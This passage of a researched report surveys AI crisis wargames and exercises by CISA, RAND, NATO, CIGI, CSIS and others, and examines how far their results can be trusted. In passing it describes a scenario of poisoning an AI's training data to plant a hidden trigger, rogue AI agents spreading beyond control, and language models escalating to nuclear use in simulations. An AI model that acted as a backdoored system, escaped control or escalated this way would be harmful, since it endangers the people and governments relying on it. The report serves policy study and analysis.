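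Teams from NATO countries had similar difficulties. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, describes an exercise that some participants joined from Poland and others remotely from their home countries. One observer said that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other", and that the teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. Working across several time zones also made it harder for them to synchronise their responses, as it would in a real crisis.

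### Companies in the room

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) invited AI companies to the first AI exercise held by its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government and industry. The exercise took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), it lasted four hours and drew more than 50 AI experts from the US government, international government offices and the private sector. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir sent officials. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, but said the exercise explored current threats and how companies and the government could share information about them.

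A second exercise followed in September 2024. In January 2025, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI-related security incidents.

In *Thoughts*, a blog post, a participant writing as josephtlucas praises the exercise and supports the partnership, but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. He points out that the organisations in the partnership may be one another's customers, suppliers and competitors. Government departments also differ in their powers and missions, so a company might talk to one and avoid another. He suspects that existing channels may already be adequate, and that companies hold back because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. If he is right, a new reporting channel would achieve little unless the government also made sharing safer, more worthwhile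 or compulsory.

He also questions whether AI security incidents differ much from other kinds. His first impression is that AI is a technique people will use in many fields, and that existing procedures in those fields can adapt to it, even if attacks become faster. Much of the evidence from Malaysia and NATO fits this view. Agencies that do not coordinate and investigations with no next step would also cause trouble in an ordinary cyberattack or a flood. The problems with FlowGPT's developer fit it less well. A government can send its own engineers to assess flood damage, but the Cabinets in the European sessions needed help from the company that built the model to judge what it could do.

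AI systems can also be attacked. *AI & Cyber* (2025) is a facilitators' briefing for an exercise that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, prepared for the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. The fictional victims include an airport and a finance company. One line of attack corrupts an AI system's training data and plants a hidden trigger, so that the system later becomes unreliable. Officials facing such an attack would need to find out whether they could still trust their own AI tools. Governments would need different technical skills for this than for assessing whether a company's new model is dangerous.

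### Canada's workshop and cooperation with rivals

The Canadian workshop of 26 March 2025 was less like a game than any of these exercises, because participants did not have to make decisions in a simulated crisis. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss what five possible futures for 2030 would mean for national security. In the mildest, AI hardly improves. In others, two or more actors control superintelligent systems, or only one does, and in the worst nobody can control them.

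CIGI concludes that managing the risks will probably require significant international cooperation, including between rival AI powers. It recommends arms-control agreements to reduce the danger of a war that AI triggers or accelerates. It also suggests that governments consider agreeing on procedures that make sabotage and retaliation predictable, so that sudden escalation is less likely. If the leading powers will not cooperate yet, it recommends that other governments lay the foundations of an agreement those powers could join later. This is especially relevant to a country like Canada, which cannot settle the matter with Washington or Beijing by itself.

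It is hard to know how much of this came from the officials. The CIGI initiative that co-hosted the workshop exists to advance international governance of AI. Before the workshop, participants received a background paper on the scenarios and their implications, and CIGI drew its main messages from both the discussion and the background literature. CIGI let participants comment on a draft but states that the final report does not necessarily reflect all their views. The workshop shows that a government office was willing to co-host a discussion in which cooperation with rivals was a serious option, but not that Canadian officials favour such cooperation.

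### Findings that recur

Some findings recur in exercises with different organisers and scenarios, so they are less likely to result from one designer's choices. One is the need for clear thresholds. The European officials wanted them for AI incidents, and ISIS Malaysia recommended a "traffic light" system to clarify when a mixture of disinformation and attacks on infrastructure threatens the national interest. RAND's economic games led to a similar proposal for releasing emergency money. Because ISIS Malaysia worked separately from RAND, its recommendation provides more independent support than another RAND game would.

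Most of the evidence that governments need their own capacity to evaluate AI comes from exercises that used RAND's method. Players in the European sessions wanted this capacity, and Smith and colleagues recommend it after the economic games so that officials do not have to rely on companies' own reports. In Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency, players wanted a related capability, rapid analysis of AI and cyber evidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the exercises shared a method and because one of the partners in the European sessions, the UK AI Security Institute, does this kind of evaluation itself. The argument for evaluation capacity does not depend on the agreement, though, because any regulator that has only a company's account of its own product is in a weak position.

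Both RAND's and CISA's exercises raised concerns about getting information from developers. The societal warfare report recommends forming partnerships with AI developers and platforms before a crisis, and the economic report recommends playbooks for everything from routine information sharing to emergency intervention in a company. The European sessions had no company players to explain what information a developer might refuse to share, or on what terms it would agree. CISA's exercise included companies, and the doubts josephtlucas raised afterwards suggest that officials playing alone may underestimate how hard it is to get this information.

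Poor coordination was another recurring problem, between agencies in Malaysia, between ministries in NATO countries, and between federal and state governments in RAND's societal warfare games. The European officials also found international negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun. Poor coordination is the least surprising finding and probably the most reliable, since it appeared across different organisers, countries and scenarios, and many of the players came from the agencies concerned.

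Other results have so far come only from particular scenarios and may not hold elsewhere. The difficulty of acting against a state-funded company came up in the FlowGPT scenario, and the concern about shrinking tax revenue came up in RAND's economic games. Malaysia's question about the Attorney General depends on its own legal arrangements. These points may still be important. For example, a government that has invested heavily in an AI developer has good reason to take the FlowGPT result seriously.

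Even the recurring findings are mostly things that players or organisers wanted governments to have, and the exercises provide better evidence of the problems than of these remedies. The European officials lost time without agreed triggers, so it was reasonable to ask for them, but the organisers did not report comparing Cabinets that had triggers with Cabinets that did not. Triggers could also have drawbacks that a session without them would not reveal. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it, and a low threshold could mean calling in ministers so often that they stopped paying attention.

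### What governments and companies have done with them

CISA's playbook is the clearest case of a government acting after an AI exercise. CISA was already preparing it when it held the first exercise, so the exercises probably influenced its contents but not the decision to write it. The playbook is also a modest result, because it is a guide to voluntary cooperation that companies can ignore.

No government is publicly known to have changed a law, a budget or a crisis plan because of any of the other exercises described here. The European results came out only in July 2026, so there has been little time to act on them. Governments also tend to keep this kind of work private, and CISA would not say what incident its players had faced. Officials may have revised an internal plan after one of these sessions without saying so publicly.

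According to Curi (2026), *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios report of 9 October 2026, senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. They assume that Democrats will do well in the November midterm elections and then move fast to shut down AI, but will run into difficulties because members of Congress may not understand the technology, much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and people can already download many open-weight models.

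Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but want to shape the laws that politicians would reach for after a disaster. If this is accurate, the companies are rehearsing how to influence a government's response rather than testing their own. An OpenAI spokesperson, by contrast, said that teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not say who took part or what they decided, so it is unclear whether the companies have also practised giving a government prompt and complete information about a model that is causing harm.

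## What do players do when they face a rival state developing AI?

The attackers in the European sessions were criminals, but other AI games centre on a rival state, nearly always China. Players race against the rival but also make deals with it. In RAND's exercises, whether Americans would treat China as an enemy or want its help depended on how they read the evidence.

### How Intelligence Rising works

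Intelligence Rising began with almost no rules. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe its first two years, when they held more than 30 events for groups of 3 to 70 people. Players chose their own roles, such as presidents, generals, company heads or campaigners, and could attempt anything they had time for. Some started secret research projects, spied on other organisations or poached their engineers. A game typically had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated, acted privately, then publicly, and heard from the facilitator how the world had changed.

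Players had to pursue their roles' goals within realistic limits, but without being too cautious. Roughly one action in ten should be one they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. If people could judge such odds well, surprising deals between rivals would be about as common in games as in reality. Few people can, so the number of deals in a set of games is a poor guide to how likely they are.

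One of these early games, held in Cambridge, had three players, who acted as presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In the game's 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, but most people were content because of social support such as a universal basic income. Somebody had built AGI, and the sources who confirmed this to the New York Times had between 25% and 75% confidence that it was safe. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. The facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved, so this future reflects the facilitator's imagination as much as the players' choices.

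Avin and colleagues built a more structured version for eight players because the loose format made patterns hard to find. Four play the presidents of China and the United States, China's defence minister and the American secretary of defense. The other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a Chinese technology company). Each player gets one sheet about their character and another about their organisation.

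Research follows a technology tree, in which players must make progress on earlier technologies to unlock later ones. Each technology also lets teams develop new products and capabilities. Companies must choose between products that earn money soon and riskier research that might lead to a far more powerful system. Governments must decide whether to use new capabilities for military purposes or social control, and whether to pay for damage their companies cause.

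Each organisation has a limited amount of AI "talent" to divide between projects, and can run any project in public or in secret, so its rivals may not know how much talent a project has. Players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project to find out whether it succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that success requires at least one six. One unit of talent then gives a 17% chance, three give 42% and six give 67%. A team with more talent will usually get ahead, but it can still fail while a weaker team succeeds.

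The designers also added "world chaos", a single measure of global instability. It covers harm AI does to the world at large, including the possibility that excitement about AI could distract governments from problems such as inequality and climate change.

Dice determine the outcome of research, but the facilitator judges most other moves. The early games ended with a discussion in which the facilitator revealed whatever had been secret, and players assessed how well they had met their goals and recorded any rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues thought this discussion was crucial for correcting the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

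### Agreements that form and fail

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who led the 43 later games, found that races between the teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did challenges to them. Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology.

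The game does not validate its findings about races, because it puts states and companies into something like a race from the beginning. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce partly to create tension, which they hoped would push players towards more creative solutions. The facilitators also decide much of what happens when a team hurries, so the finding that races are dangerous depends partly on their own beliefs about AI. A game of this kind can show how a race might go wrong, but not how likely a race is.

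The agreements are more informative, because players had to think of and negotiate them. But the players knew they were in a game about the dangers of AI, and some may have proposed a treaty because it seemed like the right answer. Real leaders would also have to defend such a treaty to voters, legislators or a ruling party, none of whom took part.

Under the rules, an agreement between two states to stop work on a dangerous technology might not last. A team that carries on in secret may develop the technology first if the other side keeps its promise, and a team that stops will fall behind if the other side cheats. Carrying on looks better in both cases, although both teams would be safer if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

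Playing several turns makes cooperation easier because a team that catches a cheat can retaliate later. But secret projects are hard to detect, and no team can retaliate after the last turn. Real governments do not know when their last turn will be, so promises made late in a game are probably weaker than promises between governments would be. However, if leaders believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent advantage, they might treat its arrival as the last turn.

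An agreement between governments can also fail because of a company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the difficulty of aligning corporate and national interests among their main lessons. If the American president agrees to a pause and Alphabet's players want to continue, the president has to persuade or force them to stop. China's leaders may not believe that the company has stopped, especially if it can do research in secret. Players who want a lasting agreement therefore need a way to check on companies as well as governments.

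Cybersecurity, which affects trust between rivals, was another recurring theme. If a state's AI models are easy to steal, its government may doubt that a pause will protect its lead, because a rival could take the models and continue developing them. The government may also break into the rival's systems to check whether it is keeping its promise to pause, and the rival could reasonably mistake the intrusion for theft. Inspections agreed in advance would help, although they would also show each side more of the other's work.

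The facilitators also found that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. A crisis can give rivals a reason to cooperate, or convince each of them that the other caused it. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise covered both possibilities.

### When players do not know who attacked

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players did not know who had carried out the cyberattack. They discussed the likely culprits in all four runs, and Smith and colleagues report that the players' preferred response depended on who was responsible.

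| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Possibly build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

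Players thought the United States could not both confront China and cooperate with it. If China was responsible for the attack, they wanted to act before it could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But the United States could hardly mobilise forces there while asking Beijing for deep cooperation against an AI agent. If China was innocent, confronting it could destroy the cooperation needed to stop the agent. Sharing information with China could help the attacker if China was responsible.

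The players were probably right that these responses conflict when carried out in full. Locking down networks together might require each government to tell the other which of its systems were vulnerable, and neither would do this while expecting a war. But a government can make first contact with its rival while preparing its military. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow exchanged messages while their forces were on alert. The conflict becomes serious only when one side has to reveal something valuable or take an irreversible step.

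The three explanations can also overlap. A Chinese laboratory might have built the rogue agent and lost control of it, or a terrorist group might have released it, so knowing the agent's origin would not settle whether China intended the attack. Players asked for a way to identify an AI agent's origin or owner, but to choose between confrontation and cooperation they would also need to know whether anyone still controlled it.

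In all four runs, players worried about further attacks and said that not knowing what might come next would make them favour more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. This is dangerous because a government may feel the most pressure to act when it knows least about who attacked it.

Players therefore also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested defensive measures at home, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The back channel to Beijing that players wanted could reasonably count as another no-regret response. The United States might use it to warn China if it was responsible, seek its help if it was not, or ask what Chinese officials knew, without having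 to trust the answers.

Cooperation was attractive partly because of the kind of attacker players faced. The rogue agents had no known motives, did not communicate, and were spreading worldwide, so players could imagine that China was in as much danger as the United States. Players might have been slower to seek help if the agents had attacked only American systems, or if China had offered to help in return for concessions over Taiwan.

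### When the rival is ahead

Players responded differently in Cyber Surprise, another scenario in RAND's Day After series. Faced with a Chinese advantage, they favoured acting aggressively. RAND includes Cyber Surprise among its loss-of-control games, but China's lead seems to have influenced players more than any danger the two countries might share.

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, Predd and colleagues found that players who thought AGI offered a first-mover advantage, meaning a benefit to whoever built it first, wanted a more aggressive response. If the first country to build AGI can use it to stay ahead, every month of delay is damaging, and a pause may look like surrender. If others can catch up easily, a government has time to wait, test its systems and talk to its rival. Players who agree about how far ahead China is can therefore still disagree about what to do.

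Comparing these games with Robot Insurgency suggests that players had no fixed policy towards China and could see it as an enemy or a partner, depending on the threat. The comparison is only suggestive, because the scenarios differed in much more than China's position and RAND did not have the same people play all three games.

Players can only respond to the lead they believe exists. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. A lead in AI may be at least as hard to judge, since a laboratory can keep its best model private and a test may not show everything a model can do. Intelligence Rising recreates this problem by letting players do research in secret. In one game, the person playing China, who had played before, invested heavily in secret moves early on.

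Beliefs about who is ahead can also make an agreement harder, because the leader may think it would be giving up an advantage and the other side may think a pause would keep it behind. An agreement is easier if the leader thinks its lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety, and if the other side gets something besides a promise, such as access to safety research or a share of the economic benefits. Engagement then becomes a bargain over what each side gives up for safety.

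### Crises and longer contests

RAND's short Day After exercises focus on one emergency, so players have little time to build trust or discover that a partner has cheated. The Hoover Institution's 2025 game about AI in a US-China crisis also focused on a confrontation. Crisis games are useful for studying a hotline or a decision to retaliate, but less useful for studying an agreement that governments would have to keep for years.

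RAND designed the game Tsunami to explore how developing and using AGI could change relations between states over the longer term. In the game, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), national leaders have to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems.

That wider view matters for engagement because a leader may have reasons to slow down that have nothing to do with the rival. For example, a government facing mass unemployment might welcome more time to adapt, even if it was winning the race. Players in RAND's economic games, however, worried that slower adoption would make the United States lose ground to China. If both governments were under the same domestic pressure, each would have some reason to want a joint slowdown and would know that the other did too. That would give them better grounds for trust than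 a general promise of goodwill.

RAND also has a two-player game, Breakwater. Having only two players makes the game easier to organise and repeat, and they have to deal with each other directly. But no separate players represent the companies and allies that might support or undermine a deal. Intelligence Rising is better suited to studying their influence, although having more teams makes it harder to tell why a particular agreement failed.

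### Who plays the rival, and how competent it seems

National roles can change considerably between sessions, according to one player's account of two games in the AI Futures series. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race between the United States and China. The United States led a pause in one game, and China was the cautious power in the other. Two games are too few to show which outcome is more likely, and one player cannot know everything that happened in the other teams. But the games do show that China can be careful in a game about a US-China race, and that players do not always expect Washington to be the responsible power.

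Players' views of a rival government affect whether a pause looks possible. American players who think Beijing is reckless may conclude that the safest course is to reach AGI first, and the risks they take to get there can seem justified. If they think Chinese leaders understand the danger and can control their laboratories, talking to them makes more sense. Chinese players will ask the same questions about Washington, and might reasonably doubt that an American president could make private companies stop.

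A rival seems more threatening if it is good at building powerful AI, as the response to Cyber Surprise suggests, but more useful as a partner if it is good at controlling AI. A scenario that describes China's capabilities in detail and hardly mentions its safety work therefore makes confrontation look more sensible before play begins. A scenario that gave the Chinese government perfect control over its companies would make the opposite mistake, because an agreement would look easier than it is.

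The choice of players matters too. Avin and colleagues found that many people had at least some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but far fewer knew this about the head of a technology company or AI laboratory. They also cite experiments in which people interpreted the same material differently depending on their assigned role. Someone playing China may see an American military exercise as a threat, while someone playing the United States may see it as a precaution.

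The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has tried using an AI system to play the rival. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 with members of two US House committees, one on homeland security and the other on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A bipartisan group played the United States in a scenario that began in the summer of 2027. An AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China.

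CSIS wanted to know how to strengthen American cyber defences, and an agent based on past attacks suits that purpose. It would be much less suitable for testing engagement, because records of cyber operations show how China attacks but contain little about when it would accept a deal or keep one. If the agent rejected an offer of cooperation, the lawmakers could not tell whether the Chinese government would do the same or whether the agent had seen too few examples of cooperation.

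### Russia, Iran and North Korea

None of these AI games has Russia, Iran or North Korea as the main counterpart. Such games may exist, since armed forces and intelligence agencies do not publish all their games, but there is no public set of results to compare with those from the games about China.

Organisers have used these countries in games on other subjects. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) is an interview with Yuna Wong about a defence game in which one player runs the US Department of Defense and others can play China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The American player must divide limited resources between the size, equipment and positioning of US forces while the others pursue their own strategies. Iran was also the opponent in RAND's 1995 exercise on attacks against computer networks. Neither game was about a state developing advanced AI, but organisers could adapt the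 existing material.

A game about North Korea would need a different scenario from the games about China, whose arguments about leads and joint pauses assume a rival near the front of AI development. It might begin with a government that steals a model or uses one that anyone can download. Asking such a government to pause its research would achieve little, so players would have to consider what else they wanted from it, such as a promise not to use the model against hospitals or a warning if it lost control of an AI agent. They might also have to decide whether to help a government under sanctions make its AI safer, since that help could also make the AI more useful.

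## How far can the result of an exercise be trusted?

If somebody ran a game about an unsafe AI model in North Korea, and every group of players chose to help the government make it safer, officials would still have to decide how much weight to give that result. Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about this problem at RAND in 1964, in internal drafts about crisis games that they sent each other. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprinted the exchange. According to a blog post, *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine reprinted it because he felt the issues were still relevant.

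### Levine's objections and Schelling's defence

RAND's 1964 memorandum on crisis gaming lists Levine among the participants, so he knew the games at first hand. The blog summarises his objections alongside *Perception and misperception in gaming* (2010), a later post about what players learn from one another.

Levine thought that playing a plausible scenario could make it seem probable, because players get to know that future far better than the ones nobody wrote down. He also doubted that games would produce even hypotheses worth testing, because the events were invented ("ersatz history") and the players did not share the characteristics of the leaders they represented ("ersatz people"). Finally, he expected people to misuse the results, and saw "a substantial chance" that readers would take a result for a confirmed policy conclusion if organisers worded it like one.

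The worry about plausible scenarios is especially serious for AI because there is no history to compare them with. An official who has spent two hours in an exercise fighting AI agents for control of factories has one detailed future in mind.

Schelling's defence rested on the misunderstandings that arise between teams that cannot see each other's plans. *Perception and misperception in gaming* gives an example from Jon Alterman, who wrote for CSIS about playing on the US team in a policy game. By the third move, his team believed its plan was working because its allies were doing exactly what it had hoped. Afterwards the allies explained that they had been following their own interests. American moves had rarely influenced them and had sometimes made it harder for them to do what Washington wanted. Alterman's team might never have learned this by talking only among themselves.

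Strictly speaking, the team learned only that it had misread the other players. Real allied governments might have reacted differently, and the game could not settle whether they would, because stand-ins played the allies too. Levine and Schelling were mostly right about different things. A game can reveal a mistake nobody had noticed, and people can then treat the discovery as proof of something larger.

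Organisations have a reason to manipulate wargames, because realistic games can persuade policymakers far more than models do, according to PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution. It reports that organisations have changed rules to influence outcomes and leaked results that helped their cause. A reader of an after-action report therefore needs to know who wrote the rules and who chose to publish it.

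In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, RAND researchers Averch and Lavin (1964) considered how decisions and the escalation of violence in three gaming experiments differed from those in real crises. Researchers cannot yet make the same comparison for a crisis over AGI.

### How much repetition helps

Repeating a game is the obvious remedy for a freak result, and some simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. Suppose that a share *p* of all the groups that might play would end the game differently from the groups that have played so far. The chance that one group does not is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent groups all end the same way is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

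*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

An upper limit at 95% confidence usually means that if the true share were any higher, an unbroken series of *n* identical endings would occur less than one time in 20.

| Runs that all end the same way | An AI exercise with that many runs | Highest rate of other endings that the runs leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Robot Insurgency | 53% |
| 7 | RAND's societal warfare games | 35% |
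| 10 | RAND's scenario about an AI-designed virus | 26% |
| 43 | Intelligence Rising | 7% |

For example, players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. Even so, up to about half of all similar groups might not have raised the point. The true share is probably much lower, because half is the worst case that the evidence allows and there are good reasons to want to know who attacked. But those reasons support a lower estimate more strongly than the four runs do. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, RAND would need 59 runs without an exception, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

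The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so that nothing pushes them all in the same direction. Runs that share a scenario and a facilitator are not independent. If a briefing makes a foreign government look guilty, it misleads every group. If a facilitator believes that AI races end in disaster, that belief affects the rulings in every game, however different the players are. Organisers also often recruit through their own contacts, so players may have read the same books and articles.

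If the outcomes of any two such runs have a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. Nobody has measured *r* for an AI game, but if it were a modest 0.1, Intelligence Rising's 43 games would give about as much information as eight independent ones, and the limit for something that happened in every game would rise from 7% to roughly 30%.

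With the same correlation between games, even a thousand more would give no more information than ten independent ones. Organisers who can run ten more sessions would therefore learn more if another facilitator ran some of them with a different scenario.

### Changing one factor at a time

Repeating a game can show how often players do something, but finding out why requires comparing different versions of the game. RAND tried this at the end of the Cold War. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a game that organisers could run again after changing a key variable. Researchers now call such designs experimental wargames. These games vary one factor, as Bartels's alternative conditions games do, and randomly assign groups to the different versions.

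The International Crisis Wargame, for example, tests how cyber operations affect the risk of nuclear war. Its designers developed it in December 2017 and first ran it with senior officials in May 2018. Four to six players form the cabinet of "Our State", whose neighbour, "Other State", has seized a disputed region. The two countries have equal diplomatic, economic and military strength. In a second scenario, Other State invades and threatens to use nuclear weapons.

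The experiment uses four versions of a two-page intelligence handout. Some groups learn that Other State may be able to break into the system that controls their nuclear weapons. Others learn that they can break into Other State's system. A third set of groups is told both, and the rest are told neither. The facilitator reads from a script and may not add to it. Each group writes a plan and marks its actions on a fixed list. Each player then fills in a survey, so that the designers can see who disagreed with the group.

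More than 500 players in over a hundred groups had played by the time the designers described the method. The designers later reported that groups with a vulnerable control system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, although some scholars had feared they would. Groups that had a way into the other side's system posed the greater danger, because their confidence in it encouraged them to plan aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

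This control limits what the exercise can test, because Other State never replies and a group's choices in the milder scenario have no effect on the harsher one. The design suits questions about immediate reactions to a threat, but not questions about whether two governments can build trust.

Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, kept the opposing sides. Their game is the basis of the nuclear research by Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, who helped to design it. Three players lead the fictional countries Orange, Green and Purple, and can trade, fight, form alliances and negotiate arms control agreements. Each capability has a fixed cost and effect, so the rules settle most of what a white cell would otherwise decide. Letchford and colleagues point out that researchers cannot exactly repeat a game that relies on a white cell's judgement.

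The wargame SIGNAL was designed to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as precise weapons with a small explosive yield, make nuclear use more likely. Some argue that such weapons strengthen deterrence because threats to use them are more believable. Others fear that they tempt commanders to use them and blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. Both arguments sound reasonable, and there has been no limited nuclear war to test them against. SIGNAL's designers give the weapons to some players and not others, then count how often each kind of game turns nuclear. People around the world have played the game hundreds of times, and the online version records every move and message.

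SIGNAL could be adapted to questions about engagement, since its players already make treaties. Researchers could include inspections in some games but not others, and see whether players keep their promises longer with inspections. The results would show how inspections affect people playing as Purple, one of the game's invented countries, but not whether the Chinese government would admit inspectors. The designers made the countries abstract so that players would not act out their ideas about real ones.

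Hardly any AI exercise could recruit enough people for a proper comparison. Suppose that half of all groups retaliate in a crisis without a hotline, and organisers want to know whether a hotline lowers the share to 30%. By the standard calculation, they would need about 93 groups with the hotline and 93 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five players each, that is about 930 people. The Crisis Wargame's four versions reduce the number of groups needed, because every group helps to answer both the question about vulnerability and the one about breaking in. Even so, comparing only a few groups of each kind would miss most effects of a realistic size.

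This is probably why so few people do the statistics. In a 2026 War on the Rocks article, a group of wargamers reported that most of the self-described analytic games they had reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, allow for errors and biases, or include enough control games.

Large samples also include people who have never advised a president. Reddie (2024) still listed the difference between "elite" and "non-elite" players among the method's open questions. If students and officials react to a hotline in the same way, organisers can recruit students to reach a sample of 930. Otherwise, a precise result about students could mislead a ministry. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for international relations research*, see ecological validity as a strength of wargames, meaning that the setting resembles the one in which people really make such decisions.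 Designers of experiments often have to make the setting less realistic to gain control.

### Who plays the other government

Players can't misrepresent a fictional state such as Purple, but an exercise about a real rival needs someone to play that country. Organisers can ask specialists on the country, people with general policy experience, or an AI system.

A specialist knows which institutions matter in Beijing or Tehran, what their leaders have said, and what they did in earlier crises. But specialists are scarce and expensive, and each brings personal biases. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) makes the same point about human teams that play an enemy. Specialists also disagree, so an expert in Chinese military doctrine may play a different China from an expert in Chinese technology policy, and the organisers' choice between them could decide whether a deal on AI safety looks possible.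 Finally, specialists mostly know how a government has behaved in the past, and few governments have much of a record on advanced AI.

People with no special knowledge of China often play it in exercises because they are easier to find than specialists. Some fill the gaps in their knowledge by reasoning as their own government would, which makes China easy to come to terms with. Others rely on news reports about its worst behaviour and play it as an enemy with no factions, budget limits or doubts. Either mistake distorts a test of engagement, and the organisers may not be able to tell from the transcript which one a player made.

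An AI system is cheap and can play the same role hundreds of times. Wolfe's report describes a November 2025 exercise run by the National Security Institute, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with a naval escort.

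The AI was a capable opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, it responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the UN Security Council, a ban on Arctic oil exports, staged footage and deniable underwater operations. This response split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. Both the attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised the style as Russian.

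They did not recognise the leader. The AI never made a direct nuclear threat, never reacted out of wounded pride, and never tried the private contacts between heads of state that Russia has used in crises. This was partly because the organisers had told it to give great weight to President Putin's regime without describing how he takes decisions, and had penalised escalation in its scoring.

The lack of private contacts is a serious defect for anyone rehearsing engagement, because the back channel is often what they need to practise. The AI also proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that seemed to serve no Russian purpose. In a real crisis, diplomats would have to work out whether such an offer was an opening, a delaying tactic or meaningless. In this game it was probably meaningless, and an attaché who pursued it would have learned something false about Russian diplomacy.

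### How closely AI players resemble people

Wolfe's organisers relied on expert opinion to judge the AI, while Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University compared AI and human decisions directly in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 21 teams, made up of 107 national security experts, a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate whole teams in the same crisis, including the discussion, in 80 games per model.

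In the first move, teams set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, whose accuracy and crew training varied between games. In the second, the weapon had malfunctioned and killed members of the militia, and teams responded to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were. Teams could choose from 21 actions across both moves.

People and models agreed on a good deal. The choices of both were affected by China's posture but not by the crew's training. The study found no statistically significant difference between people and GPT-3.5 in how often they chose 13 of the 21 actions. For GPT-4, the more capable model, this was true of only 8. With just 21 human teams, a test can easily miss a real difference, so even those counts may overstate the agreement. A later version of the study, with 214 experts, again found broad agreement but significant differences in particular actions.

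The simulated players' discussions were less convincing. Their statements were short, and they hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

That last result should worry anyone who uses a model to play a particular government. If a model ignores the difference between a pacifist and a sociopath, it may also ignore the difference between a cautious Chinese leadership and a reckless one. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better. Organisers can test this with little effort by playing the same scenario with opposite descriptions of the rival and checking whether the model's decisions change.

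### Why AI players escalate

Other researchers have found AI players very warlike, and in 2026 they disagreed about the cause. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed the models' training text, which contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about how to de-escalate, so they expect a model's reasoning to lead it to escalate. The disagreement matters for engagement because an AI rival with a built-in tendency to escalate would make every offer look naive.

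Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations. Wargamers replied in War on the Rocks with a small experiment in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, that had a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players launched nuclear weapons.

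The wargamers suggest that escalation depends on the objectives a game gives its players, but they admit that three versions with a few runs each cannot establish this. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players invent moves instead of choosing from a menu, and they do not know which difference mattered.

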